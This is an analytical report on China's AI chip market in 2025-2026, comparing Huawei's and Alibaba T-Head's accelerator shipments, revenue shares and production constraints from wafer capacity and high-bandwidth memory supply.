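Suppliers shipped about 4 million cards in China in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). Nvidia shipped more than half of them, and Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million. Baptista and Pan of Reuters reported in October 2026 that suppliers shipped another 2.008 million in the first half of that year. Nvidia's shipments were 44% lower than a year earlier, and Huawei shipped nearly as many cards as Nvidia.

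In the table, "about" marks numbers calculated from rounded shares.

| Supplier | Cards, 2025 | Share | Cards, first half of 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 55% | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head | 265,000 | 7% | about 141,000 | 7% |
| AMD | 160,000 | 4% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% | about 100,000 | 5% |
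| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 3% | about 80,000 | 4% |
| Hygon | about 83,000 | 2% | about 60,000 | 3% |
| All suppliers | about 4 million | 100% | 2.008 million | 100% |

Huawei shipped 3.1 times as many cards as T-Head in 2025 and about 4.1 times as many in early 2026. The second ratio is less exact because T-Head's 7% market share is rounded and could be anywhere from 6.5% to 7.5%. In that range, T-Head shipped between 131,000 and 151,000 cards and Huawei shipped 3.8 to 4.4 times as many, so the gap was wider than in 2025 even at the low end. T-Head's market share stayed the same while Huawei's grew by eight percentage points.

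Much of Huawei's increase came before 2026. It shipped a little over 300,000 cards in the first half of 2025, which leaves roughly 500,000 for the second half, so the 572,000 it shipped in the first half of 2026 were perhaps 15% more than in the previous six months. T-Head's 2025 shipments can't be split by half-year, but it shipped only about 6% more cards in the first half of 2026 than in an average half of 2025, compared with 41% more for Huawei.

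Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, is also gaining on T-Head. It shipped fewer than half as many cards as T-Head in 2025 but about 70% as many in early 2026 (between 60% and 85%, allowing for rounding). On these figures, T-Head grew more slowly than any of the other four Chinese companies in the table. This may be partly because buyers who knew T-Head would launch the M890 in May waited for it. If so, T-Head's figures should improve in the second half of the year.

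#### How far to trust the count

IDC's figures for different periods are mostly consistent. The growth rates in Baptista and Pan's report imply total shipments of 1.90 million in the first half of 2025. *Chinese AI chips gain huge traction in market* (Ma, 2026) had earlier put IDC's count for that period at just over 1.9 million.

The reported figures for early 2026 are inconsistent. IDC counts graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of accelerator that Nvidia sells, separately from other designs. Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon reportedly shipped 95% of the 1.016 million non-GPU chips, but their shares of the whole market give them only about 88%, or 91% if Reuters rounded down all three of the smaller companies' shares. That leaves at least 40,000 chips unaccounted for. If T-Head shipped them, its share would be 9% and its gap with Huawei would be close to what it was in 2025,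 but the 95% figure could equally be wrong.

The Nvidia count is harder to interpret because IDC did not specify which products made up the 678,000, or whether they included smuggled chips that the United States bars from export to China. Folha de Pernambuco's *China* reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told shareholders around midyear that the H200 had produced no revenue in China, so the count can't have included many lawfully sold H200s. That leaves weaker models, older stock and smuggled chips, in unknown proportions.

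### Alibaba's own total

Alibaba announced in May that it had shipped more than 560,000 Zhenwu units, which China Daily (2026) and Quartz both describe as a cumulative total. T-Head had reached "several hundred thousand" by February, according to Ma's sources close to the company. Tom's Hardware was still quoting the May total in late September, although Alibaba had raised its customer count from over 400 to over 650.

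Alibaba's total of 560,000 is about 186,000 higher than IDC's figures for 2025 and 2026 imply. IDC counted 265,000 T-Head cards shipped in 2025 and about 141,000 in the first half of 2026. If shipments were steady in that half, about 109,000 of those had shipped by 20 May, the day of the announcement, bringing the total since the start of 2025 to about 374,000. T-Head must have shipped the rest before 2025, or Alibaba counts units that IDC misses.

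Shipments before 2025 are plausible, since Alibaba could have been installing the 810E in its own data centres for years before the official launch. Still, 186,000 cards is a lot for an unadvertised product. For comparison, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts Huawei's shipments for all of 2024 at 507,000.

IDC could also be missing some units. It may record a card when a server containing it reaches a customer, while Alibaba may record a chip as soon as T-Head delivers it to another part of the group. Spare cards and cards waiting for servers would then appear only in Alibaba's total. Each explanation probably accounts for part of the difference.

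In the extreme case, if T-Head shipped nothing before 2025 and IDC missed all of the remaining 186,000 chips that year, T-Head's 2025 shipments would be about 451,000, and Huawei's lead would shrink from 3.1 times to 1.8 times. So even this reading of Alibaba's announcement doesn't put T-Head level with Huawei in 2025, unless IDC greatly overcounted Huawei's shipments. That is unlikely, because SemiAnalysis's estimate of Huawei's shipments that year, 805,000, is within 1% of IDC's. However, the two estimates may draw on some of the same suppliers and so may not be fully independent.

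### The claim of 1.3 million

The press has also reported a much larger combined figure of over 1.3 million Ascend and Zhenwu chips shipped to enterprise clients in 2025. IDC's figures for the two companies add up to 1.077 million. Even the extreme case above, with every doubtful Zhenwu chip assigned to 2025, gives 1.263 million.

Someone most likely added Huawei's one-year figure of 812,000 to Alibaba's cumulative 560,000 to get 1.372 million. The two numbers appear side by side in Mint's May 2026 article *China's AI chip push is turning US sanctions into an opportunity*. Mint dates Huawei's figure to 2025 but gives no date for Alibaba's, so a reader could easily assume that both were for the same year. Mint also reports that Alibaba shipped its chips to around 400 enterprise customers, which would explain the "enterprise clients". The article is not carefully written, and at one point it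 credits Nvidia with the roadmap that Alibaba presented.

The mix-up is unproven, because Mint did not add the numbers, and 1.372 million would more naturally be called "nearly 1.4 million". IDC's 2025 figures for Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon add up to 1.309 million, which is closer to the claimed figure, so someone may have attributed a total for four companies to two. But that would not explain the enterprise clients, and Mint's article pairs exactly the two companies in the claim.

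Either way, 560,000 chips is too high a figure for T-Head's 2025 shipments. Using it understates Huawei's lead, because it implies that Huawei shipped less than 1.5 times as many chips as T-Head that year.

References to "enterprise clients" are also misleading. China Daily reported Alibaba as saying that the Zhenwu series had shipped 560,000 units and served over 400 customers. Several outlets combined the two statements and reported that the chips had shipped to those customers. But a company can count as a customer if it briefly rents a few chips through Alibaba's cloud, without receiving any.

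### What a unit leaves out

The 910C is much faster than the 810E, so card counts alone don't measure how much computing power each company has shipped. The 910C does about 0.78 PFLOPS at FP16 and the 810E perhaps 0.15 to 0.2, judging by its comparisons with the H20 and the M890.

SemiAnalysis breaks down its 2025 count by Ascend model, so the count can be weighted by speed. Of the 805,000 units, 653,000 were 910Cs. Most of the rest were presumably 910Bs, an older single-die model about half as fast. Huawei's cards would then have had a combined speed of about 570,000 PFLOPS, compared with 40,000 to 53,000 for T-Head's 265,000 cards. By that measure, Huawei's 2025 total was 11 to 14 times T-Head's.

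T-Head was closer to Huawei in memory than in computing power. The 810E has 96 GB, not much less than the 910C's 128 GB and more than the 910B's 64 GB. Huawei shipped about 3.7 times as much accelerator memory as T-Head, a lead only slightly larger than its lead in cards. T-Head's cards were therefore probably more competitive for running chatbots than their computing power suggests, but they were far behind for training.

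SemiAnalysis' figures also imply that Huawei's 805,000 units contained about 1.46 million dies, so mistaking dies for cards would nearly double its shipments.

The mix of models is changing at both companies. T-Head's cards in early 2026 must have been mostly 810Es, since the M890 arrived late in the half-year. If the M890 is three times as fast, 140,000 of them have the computing power of 420,000 older cards. T-Head could then ship the same number of cards in the second half and deliver up to three times the computing power, but IDC's count would show no growth. Huawei's next step is harder to judge. Its 950PR adds FP8 and FP4, but Huawei's Eric Xu said in September that supply was still small.

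Even cards with the same chip can differ in speed and memory. Xu's roadmap gave the 950PR 2 PFLOPS at FP4 and 128 GB of memory. 莊's July article in the Taiwanese financial press, *《經濟學人》輝達中國市占跌至8%*, lists 1.56 PFLOPS and 112 GB, also from Huawei's published specifications. Huawei may be selling cards with part of the chip switched off, a common way to use chips with small defects.

### Market shares by revenue

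Bernstein, an American investment research firm, ranks the suppliers by the value of their sales. It estimates the Chinese AI chip market at $20.4 billion for 2025, according to ServerNews' *Huawei сравняла долю с NVIDIA на китайском рынке ИИ-чипов*. Huawei and Nvidia had about 40% each, Cambricon and Hygon 4% each, and T-Head 3%.

Nvidia's 40% share of revenue and 55% share of cards are compatible if Huawei earned more per card. This is possible despite Nvidia's reputation for high prices, because many of the Nvidia cards sold in China were slowed-down or cheaper models. The figures imply that Huawei earned about $10,000 a card and Nvidia about $3,700. Nvidia's average is too low even for the H20, which sold for more than $10,000, so IDC must be counting many cheaper cards or cards that Bernstein leaves out.

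Bernstein's figure for T-Head is even harder to reconcile with IDC's. A 3 per cent share of the market is about $610 million, or $2,300 for each of the 265,000 cards in IDC's count. A card comparable to the H20 would sell for several times that on the open market. At $10,000 each, $610 million would pay for only 61,000 cards, less than a quarter of IDC's count. Bernstein probably leaves out most of the cards that T-Head supplied to Alibaba's own cloud, or values them at an internal price. He Hui of the research firm Omdia told Ma that T-Head had benefited from "massive internal demand", which a revenue estimate can miss.

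IDC's count is the better guide to how much T-Head hardware is in use, because cards supplied within Alibaba add as much to China's computing power as cards sold to outside customers. Bernstein's figure is closer to a measure of how much T-Head has sold.

#### An old forecast for 2026

Bernstein's most quoted forecast for 2026 gives Huawei about 50% of China's AI chip market and Nvidia 8%. TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025) reported these figures in December 2025, along with a 2026 share of 12% for AMD. At the time, Bernstein estimated Nvidia's 2025 share at 54%, but it soon cut that estimate to about 40%.

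ServerNews described two scenarios. Without H200 sales, Nvidia's share would fall to 8% and Huawei's would reach 55–60%. With those sales, Nvidia would keep 30–35% and Huawei would have 45–48%. Later coverage mostly omitted these conditions. *Chinese company unveils new-generation AI chip* (Zhang, 2026) repeated the 8% and 50% figures in September, citing a June Washington Post article.

In July 莊 presented the same three percentages, from The Economist, as the current state of the market: Huawei at 50% with $12.1 billion, AMD at 12% with $3.0 billion and Nvidia at 8% with $2.0 billion. They match the December forecast exactly, so they are probably the forecast itself and are little evidence of what happened in 2026. The $12.1 billion figure for Huawei does have some support. In May, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reported that the company expected about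 $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, based on orders it had already received.

In the July figures, Alibaba has $1.2 billion in revenue, about 5% of the market. On those figures, Huawei would have 10 times Alibaba's revenue in 2026, down from about 13 times in 2025, while its lead in the number of cards was growing.

| Measure | Huawei's lead over T-Head | Basis |
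|---|---|---|
| Cards, 2025 | 3.1 times | IDC |
| Accelerator memory, 2025 | About 3.7 times | IDC, and SemiAnalysis' mix of models |
| Arithmetic speed at FP16, 2025 | 11 to 14 times | The same, with estimated speeds |
| Revenue, 2025 | About 13 times | Bernstein |
| Cards, first half of 2026 | 3.8 to 4.4 times | IDC |
| Revenue, 2026 | About 10 times | Bernstein's forecast |

The narrowing of the revenue gap could come from T-Head selling more cards outside the group or from the M890's higher price. The narrowing is only a forecast, though, and a small change in T-Head's 3% for 2025 would alter the trend. If the true figure was 3.5%, Huawei's lead that year was a little over 11 times.

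莊 explains that Bernstein's 8% figure for Nvidia covers only shipments that comply with US export rules, including low-end products and small quantities under special licences. It excludes smuggled chips. IDC's figure of 678,000 Nvidia cards in six months cannot be reconciled with revenue of $2.0 billion for the whole year. Even if Nvidia had earned all of that revenue by June, the cards would have cost less than $3,000 each.

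### High-end chips only

Like IDC, the Taiwanese technology publisher DIGITIMES counts units, but it includes fewer kinds of chip. Its *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) forecast in April that Chinese vendors would ship 2.123 million high-end accelerators for cloud data centres in 2026, up 136%. That growth rate implies about 900,000 in 2025, a little over half of the 1.65 million Chinese cards in IDC's count.

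The missing 750,000 cards probably fall outside DIGITIMES' definition of high-end, and many of them may be T-Head's. If DIGITIMES had included all of Huawei's roughly 800,000 cards, only 100,000 would remain for all other Chinese companies combined, but T-Head alone shipped 265,000. DIGITIMES must therefore have classed most 810Es, or many older Ascends, as below high-end. Part of the 136% growth could then come from companies replacing cards below the threshold with cards above it. T-Head, for example, might add to that growth by moving from the 810E to the M890, even if it shipped no more cards in total.

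DIGITIMES expected Huawei to take more than half of the domestic market, with T-Head among the competitors far behind. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) put the combined share of Chinese chips above 50% in July. IDC's figures are consistent with that, since the five Chinese companies in the table had 47% of shipments in early 2026 and smaller Chinese suppliers shared the remaining 19% with AMD.

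### Whether Ascend outsells Nvidia in China

Xu told reporters on 17 September that reliable data on Nvidia's share in China were hard to find but that he thought Ascend's should be higher, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*, published that day. Huawei provided no figures. In the transcript that Huawei (2026) released two weeks later, Xu repeats that the data are hard to collect but says more firmly that Ascend has passed Nvidia, based on the data Huawei has collected. The difference may be due only to translation. By October, ServerNews was reporting in the headline of *Глава Huawei* (2026) that Ascend had already overtaken Nvidia in sales.

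IDC's count does not support Xu's claim for the first half of 2026, when Nvidia was still 106,000 cards ahead of Huawei. But Nvidia's lead had been about 900,000 a year earlier, so Huawei could well have overtaken it in the third quarter. Revenue figures support Xu better, since Bernstein put the two companies level in 2025 and Nvidia has earned little in China since. Huang has also said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero, although IDC's count suggests that many Nvidia cards still reach Chinese data centres.

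Baptista and Pan reported that IDC expected total shipments to grow 19% in 2026, to about 4.8 million cards, and GPU shipments to fall 9%. GPU shipments had fallen 26% in the first half, so the forecast depends on a recovery in the second half, most of which would have to come from Nvidia. That looks doubtful, because some 600,000 of Nvidia's H200s were still in Hong Kong in November. If those cards stay out of the mainland, Huawei and T-Head will both end the year with larger shares than they would otherwise have had, without shipping any more chips and without T-Head getting any closer to Huawei.

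## How many chips each company can make

Neither Huawei nor T-Head publishes its output, so analysts estimate how many chips each can supply. They take the number of wafers, or silicon discs, that factories use for a given chip each month, multiply it by the number of dies on a wafer and by the yield (the share of dies that work), then divide by the number of dies in each chip. The result is an upper limit, because every finished chip also needs memory. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question*, an analysis of whether China can do without Nvidia, uses the same quantities. It suggests that Chinese designers could reach reasonable yields with smaller dies and advanced packaging.

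### A worked example

Outsiders have estimated most of the figures needed to calculate how many Ascend 950 chips Huawei can make. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, says each chip contains two computing dies of about 400 square millimetres. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 140 of these dies.

SMIC does not publish its yields, so this estimate of the 950's yield is a guess. Epoch AI assumes, for illustration, that 70% of the dies work for a phone chip with an area of 137 square millimetres. Defects land on a wafer more or less at random, so the chance that a die has none falls exponentially with its area. The 950's die is 2.9 times as large as the phone chip's, so its yield would be about 35% (0.7 to the power of 2.9), or 49 good dies per wafer.

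If SMIC allocates 3,000 wafers a month to the Ascend 950, a year's production would yield about 1.76 million good dies. At two dies per chip, that is enough for 880,000 chips. About 700,000 of them would survive packaging if the success rate is 80%, the figure Epoch AI uses for earlier Ascends.

Those chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In September 2025 SemiAnalysis expected ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of conventional memory, to produce about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM, which would be 1.5 million stacks. The 96 GB version of the 950DT needs four 24 GB stacks, so 1.5 million stacks of that size would fill 375,000 packages, of which 300,000 would work. Huawei would have to store the dies left without memory.

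| Case | Chips the dies allow | Chips the memory allows | Finished chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die yield 35%, 2 million stacks | 700,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Die yield 20% | 400,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Die yield 10% | 200,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 |
| Die yield 50% | 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Half as much memory again | 700,000 | 450,000 | 450,000 |
| Three times the memory | 700,000 | 900,000 | 700,000 |

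In this example, SMIC's yield could fall to 20% or rise to 50% without changing the number of finished chips, but more memory stacks would increase it. The number also depends on which version Huawei builds. If it built only the 144 GB version on its roadmap, the same memory supply would be enough for 200,000 chips instead of 300,000.

Yield affects how many wafers Huawei must buy, and it probably explains why the 950's dies are smaller than those of the 910C, which measure about 665 square millimetres. At the same defect density, only 18% of the larger dies would work, and a wafer would supply seven 910Cs, compared with 24 of the 950. Real yields may be higher than this simple formula predicts, because a designer can switch off the faulty part of a die and sell the rest.

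### Who makes Huawei's dies

Huawei's shipments through 2025 show little about how many chips SMIC can make, because dies from TSMC could have covered all the Ascends Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through a company called Sophgo. On SemiAnalysis' figures, the Ascends shipped in those two years contained at most about 2.2 million dies, and making them required at most about 2.8 million, allowing for packaging losses.

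SemiAnalysis expected that stock to run out by about June 2026, but expected SMIC to have enough capacity by then. It estimated SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres (nm) and below to be 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. 聯合新聞網's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, a Taiwanese summary of a Wall Street Journal report from July 2026, gives only about 30,000 advanced wafers a month for all of China in 2025, with plans for more than 500,000 by 2030. The 3,000 wafers in the example would be 7% of SemiAnalysis' figure for 2025 and 10% of the Journal's.

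SMIC also takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates cited by Tom's Hardware. An Ascend delivered in December began as a wafer in April, so by late spring it was too late to add many chips to 2026's total.

SMIC makes the 950 on its N+3 process, according to Tom's Hardware and Epoch AI. Tom's Hardware describes the process as 7 nm-class and Epoch AI places it between 5 and 7 nm, but the difference is mainly in naming, since these labels no longer correspond to any measurement on the chip. Transistor density is more informative. By Epoch AI's figures, N+3 fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin.

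### Estimates of Huawei's output in 2026

Forecasts for 2026 range from a few hundred thousand Ascends to 2 million. SemiAnalysis warned in September 2025 that production would fall. It estimated that CXMT's HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and that Huawei could not make even a million chips without more foreign memory. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, published the same month, reported that Huawei planned to make about 1.6 million dies in 2026, up from at most a million in 2025. The plan included 100,000 chips with four dies each. If all the other chips had two dies each, the total would be 700,000 chips.

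By July 2026 the Journal's sources expected about 1.5 million chips, twice as many as in 2025. Epoch AI also estimates 1.5 million and divides them by their memory:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower kind that is not HBM, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and a smaller company, XMC |
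| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

Epoch AI bases its 910C estimate on Huawei's remaining stock of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million 16 GB HBM stacks by the end of 2024, and Epoch AI assumes that 80% of them, or about 166 million GB, went to Huawei. Production since then used about 122 million GB, including packaging losses, which left about 45 million. At 128 GB per chip and an 80% packaging yield, that is enough for 280,000 910Cs. Epoch AI adds 150,000 chips because it thinks smuggled memory replaced part of the stockpile in 2025.

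The smuggling estimate is the weakest part, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Two distributors of Samsung products had unusually high revenue. Epoch AI treats the excess as sales of smuggled HBM and divides it by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. If the distributors charged twice as much, the same revenue would represent half as much memory.

Epoch AI notes that its total of 1.5 million chips matches the Journal's, but the two figures are not independent. Half of Epoch AI's total is the 950PR, and it takes that number from Huawei's own target, which Tom's Hardware reported in May. Tom's Hardware applies the 750,000 target to the 950PR alone, while the Journal's figure is for the Ascend 950 in general. If the Journal is right, the other 750,000 chips must be older models, and Epoch AI finds enough memory for only 430,000 of those.

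Huawei shipped 572,000 cards in the first half of 2026, by IDC's count, about twice as many as SemiAnalysis thought Chinese HBM could support all year. SemiAnalysis was right that HBM was scarce, but it had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei then designed the 950PR around that slower memory. Leftover foreign HBM must have helped too.

To reach 1.5 million, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 cards in the second half, 62% more than in the first. The 950PR was due to reach full volume in that period, so this is possible. But Eric Xu said in September that supplies of the chip were still small, which makes it look optimistic. A total between 1.2 and 1.5 million seems more likely. Even 1.2 million would be about 50% more than in 2025.

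Generous forecasts and company targets have both been wrong. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, described its assumption of 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025 as "very aggressive", and it was double the highest public estimate. IDC later counted 812,000. The same analysis assumed 2 million for 2026, which Huawei will almost certainly not reach. Cambricon looks even less likely to reach its 2026 target of 500,000 chips, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, since it shipped only about 100,000 in the first half. Analysts can use supply estimates to identify the scarcest part and, if the assumptions hold, to set a limit on output. They can't use them to detect a hidden stockpile or predict that a designer will switch to another kind of memory.

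### Who makes T-Head's chips

Alibaba has not said which foundry makes the M890 or the V900, what process it uses, or who supplies the memory. No one has published a production estimate for T-Head comparable to those for Huawei, and outsiders could not calculate one with much confidence without knowing the die sizes.

The best clues to how the 810E is made come from the PPU, an earlier T-Head accelerator with matching memory and interconnect. Peddie, in *Alibaba’s T-Head PPU*, and TrendForce both report that the PPU is built on a Chinese 7 nm process and has 96 GB of HBM2E, an older generation of HBM. SMIC is the obvious candidate for the manufacturer, though neither source names it.

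ServerNews' *Alibaba представила ИИ-ускоритель Zhenwu M890, который втрое быстрее предшественника* says that T-Head makes the M890 with processes that Chinese factories can use without US-controlled lithography machines. Компьютерное Обозрение's *T-Head представила AI-прискорювач Zhenwu M890* attributes the same claim to The Next Web, so the two reports may share a single source. ServerNews also quotes Counterpoint Research, which questioned how many M890s Alibaba could get from local foundries such as SMIC. These reports make SMIC the likely manufacturer but do not confirm it. TSMC is unlikely because US rules make it hard for any Chinese designer to have a powerful accelerator made there.

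Peddie says the M890 uses HBM3, the generation after HBM2E, but doesn't name a supplier. T-Head's three Zhenwu chips, the 810E, M890 and V900, have 96, 144 and 216 GB of memory. Those capacities would fit six stacks of 16, 24 and 36 GB respectively, all standard sizes. A 36 GB stack would normally be HBM3E, the generation after HBM3. If T-Head has used six stacks in each chip, the V900 probably needs HBM3E, which is the hardest memory for China to obtain.

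SMIC's long production time makes the V900's date look even harder to meet. In August, Eddie Wu said he expected a second-generation chip to tape out and enter production in the second half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Alibaba expects second-generation T-Head chip to tape out and enter production* (2026). At eight months per wafer, chips on sale by the end of March 2027 would have had to enter the factory by the end of July, before Wu spoke. If Wu meant the V900, either SMIC is rushing T-Head's wafers, or "mass production" in the first quarter will mean that the factory has started making the chips but few customers have them.

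### Whether the two compete for the same factories

If SMIC makes Zhenwu chips, T-Head and Huawei share a supplier and probably many of its machines. Their chips may use different processes, such as an older 7 nm process for the M890 and N+3 for the 950, but SMIC can move lithography equipment between them.

How much the two companies compete for wafers depends on total capacity. If the M890 needs as much silicon as the 950 and yields as well, T-Head needs roughly 1,200 wafers a month to keep up its early 2026 pace of about 280,000 cards a year. Making 1.5 million Ascends would take about 6,400 a month. Together that is 13% of SemiAnalysis' capacity estimate for 2026, or a quarter of the Journal's lower figure for 2025. The remaining capacity also has to supply phones, Cambricon and other designers, but neither company would be leaving the other short of wafers.

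DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that production capacity would be the main limit on Chinese AI chips from 2026 to 2028, and that advanced processes were the most obvious weakness, according to 聯合新聞網. SMIC's N+3 capacity may be much smaller than its total for 7 nm and below, but no one has published a separate figure. Liang may also have been describing the shortage of finished chips that customers see, whatever its cause.

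Huawei would have the advantage in a contest for wafers. It orders several times as many chips as T-Head, works with SMIC on yields, and is adding two factories dedicated to its chips, though Tom's Hardware says it is unclear who owns them. According to Taiwan's CommonWealth Magazine, Huawei also funds Chinese efforts to replace ASML's lithography machines, which analysts expect to take years. T-Head might gain from some of this, since SemiAnalysis points out that Huawei's factories could free capacity at SMIC for other designers. The Journal also reported that Beijing was encouraging chip companies to license processes to one another.

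### The shortage of high-bandwidth memory

A manufacturer makes HBM by thinning memory dies, stacking eight or more of them and connecting them with thousands of vertical wires. One bad layer or connection can ruin the stack. US rules bar the three companies that dominate the HBM market from selling it to China. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* surveyed the country's memory factories and found that no Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume.

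CXMT is the Chinese memory maker closest to supplying HBM3E. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, it has sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and plans limited production by the end of 2026, but only 20% to 30% of its output works, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. At SK Hynix's yield, the same wafers would give CXMT between 2.3 and 3.5 times as much usable memory. One of Reuters' sources said the samples performed more like HBM3 than HBM3E.

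CXMT also gives up a lot of money on each wafer it moves to HBM. Ordinary memory is so scarce that the company made a gross margin of about 85% on its main business in the first half of 2026. HBM that fails at least 70% of the time is a poor replacement unless the government or a desperate customer pays the difference.

These reports make Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM look too high for 2026. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of the year, and that it takes five months to get from a wafer to a finished Ascend. If CXMT only begins limited production of HBM3E around December, almost none of it can reach customers in a 950DT before May 2027. CXMT may be making more of the older HBM3, but Tom's Hardware could confirm only that it had sent samples to Huawei. XMC has been building a small HBM line since early 2024, but no one has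 confirmed any output.

#### Huawei's own memory

Huawei says it designs two kinds of HBM itself, HiBL 1.0 for the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 for the 950DT. It has no memory factory and does not say who makes them. In May, Tom's Hardware named CXMT as Huawei's partner, but a later Tom's Hardware survey listed the manufacturer as unknown.

Epoch AI thinks HiBL may be less like standard HBM than like LPDDR, the cheaper memory in phones and laptops, which CXMT makes in large quantities. In a picture said to show the 950PR, the memory modules are too far from the computing dies to be HBM, and the chip has half the 910C's memory bandwidth. Tom's Hardware follows Huawei's usage and lists the 950PR card with 112 GB of HBM. Epoch AI's reading better explains how Huawei could plan 750,000 of these chips in a year when China had so little HBM.

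That workaround isn't available for the 960DT, whose 288 GB at 9.6 TB/s matches eight stacks of good HBM3E, each with 36 GB and 1.2 TB/s. CXMT's samples would fall well short of that speed if they perform like HBM3. The Information reported in November that Huawei had told some customers the chip would use mostly Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and had asked some of them to find the memory themselves. *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says* (Stan, 2026) describes one smuggling route from that report. A design firm has foreign packaging companies attach HBM to processors too weak to fall under the export rules. Couriers carry the packages from Hong Kong to the mainland, where workshops melt the solder, remove the memory and throw the processors away. Many stacks crack or warp in the process.

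A Shenzhen broker said one HBM3E unit cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a unit is a stack, the memory for one 960DT would cost $32,000, more than the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a complete 950DT. The memory for a V900 with six stacks would cost $24,000. Stan quotes TechRadar's criticism that the report relies on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes. Samsung and SK Hynix say they follow the export rules, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. The 960DT's specifications match foreign HBM3E, which supports the report but doesn't prove it, since Huawei may have set those specifications hoping that better Chinese memory would become available.

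#### Which company the shortage hurts more

Huawei loses more chips to the HBM shortage than T-Head does, because it has enough demand, and probably enough dies, for many more. T-Head looks more exposed relative to its size, because every Zhenwu chip with a known memory type uses HBM, while about half of Huawei's planned output for 2026 doesn't need true HBM if Epoch AI is right about the 950PR.

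T-Head would also struggle if it relied on Chinese HBM. If CXMT made 2 million stacks a year and Huawei took 75%, the rest would be enough for about 67,000 M890s with six stacks each, and only if Cambricon, Baidu and the others got nothing. T-Head shipped about twice that many cards in the first half of 2026. Most of these were probably 810Es, which can use the HBM2E that Chinese companies stockpiled in 2024. The M890 needs newer memory, so its supply is likely to depend on foreign HBM from old stock or smugglers until CXMT improves. 赵 reported that Wu said in September that T-Head's annual shipments would rise substantially because of better products and wide adoption, but Wu did not explain where the memory would come from.

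Alibaba has two advantages. It needs fewer chips than Huawei, and it can recover the cost of expensive memory over years of cloud rental. Alibaba has also ordered Ascend chips. If Huawei asked it to supply its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for those orders, Alibaba would have good reason to put that memory in its Zhenwu chips instead.

### Tau scaling and LogicFolding

Huawei's longer-term plan for getting more from SMIC's processes is tau scaling, which its semiconductor chief, He Tingbo, presented at a conference in Shanghai in May 2026. Tau is the Greek letter engineers use for the time a circuit takes to respond. He Tingbo proposes judging progress by reductions in signal and data delays, from the wires inside a chip to the links between servers, instead of by transistor size. In a wire, the delay depends on resistance multiplied by capacitance. Both grow with length, so halving the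 length of a plain wire cuts its delay to about a quarter.

LogicFolding applies this idea to the chip itself. Designers split a block of circuits between two layers of silicon, which the factory prints separately and bonds together through tiny copper pads. A signal that used to travel across the die can then take a short vertical path to the other layer. Shorter wires also save space and power because they need fewer buffers, the small amplifying circuits placed along long wires.

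The first such product is a Kirin phone processor due in autumn 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei claims sanctions-busting breakthrough with 1.4nm-class chips by 2031* reports that Huawei promises 55% more transistors per unit of area and 41% better power efficiency. Epoch AI instead reports a 41% reduction in power, which would be a much larger improvement because a chip that does the same work with 41% less power is 69% more efficient. Huawei aims to reach the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031.

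The density figure divides the number of transistors in both layers by the area of one, so a second layer can double it without making any transistor smaller. *Huawei Unveils New 1.4nm-Equivalent Chip Strategy That Could Circumvent US Sanctions* summarises a Reuters report in which analysts objected that equivalent density is not the same as a true 1.4 nm process. Epoch AI expects Huawei's version to be worse in power efficiency, yield and cost.

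Two stacked layers may not be enough for Huawei's 2031 target of 400 million transistors per square millimetre, up from a planned 292 million in 2030. Its unstacked phone chip of 2025 had 155 million per square millimetre, so two such layers could hold at most 310 million. Reaching 400 million would require a third layer, denser circuits or both, and Huawei has not said how it will do so.

Stacking is also harder for AI accelerators than for phone chips. Stacked circuits are harder to cool, as The Daily Upside's *Huawei's Chip Plans* notes, and an accelerator uses hundreds of watts where a phone chip uses perhaps ten. Yield would be lower too. If a factory bonds whole wafers together, it cannot remove the bad dies first, so both dies in each pair have to work. At the defect density in the earlier example, 49% of stacked phone chips would work, but only about 12% of stacked dies the size of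 the 950's, before counting bonding failures. "We shouldn't believe it until we see it," Chris Miller, the author of *Chip War*, told The Daily Upside.

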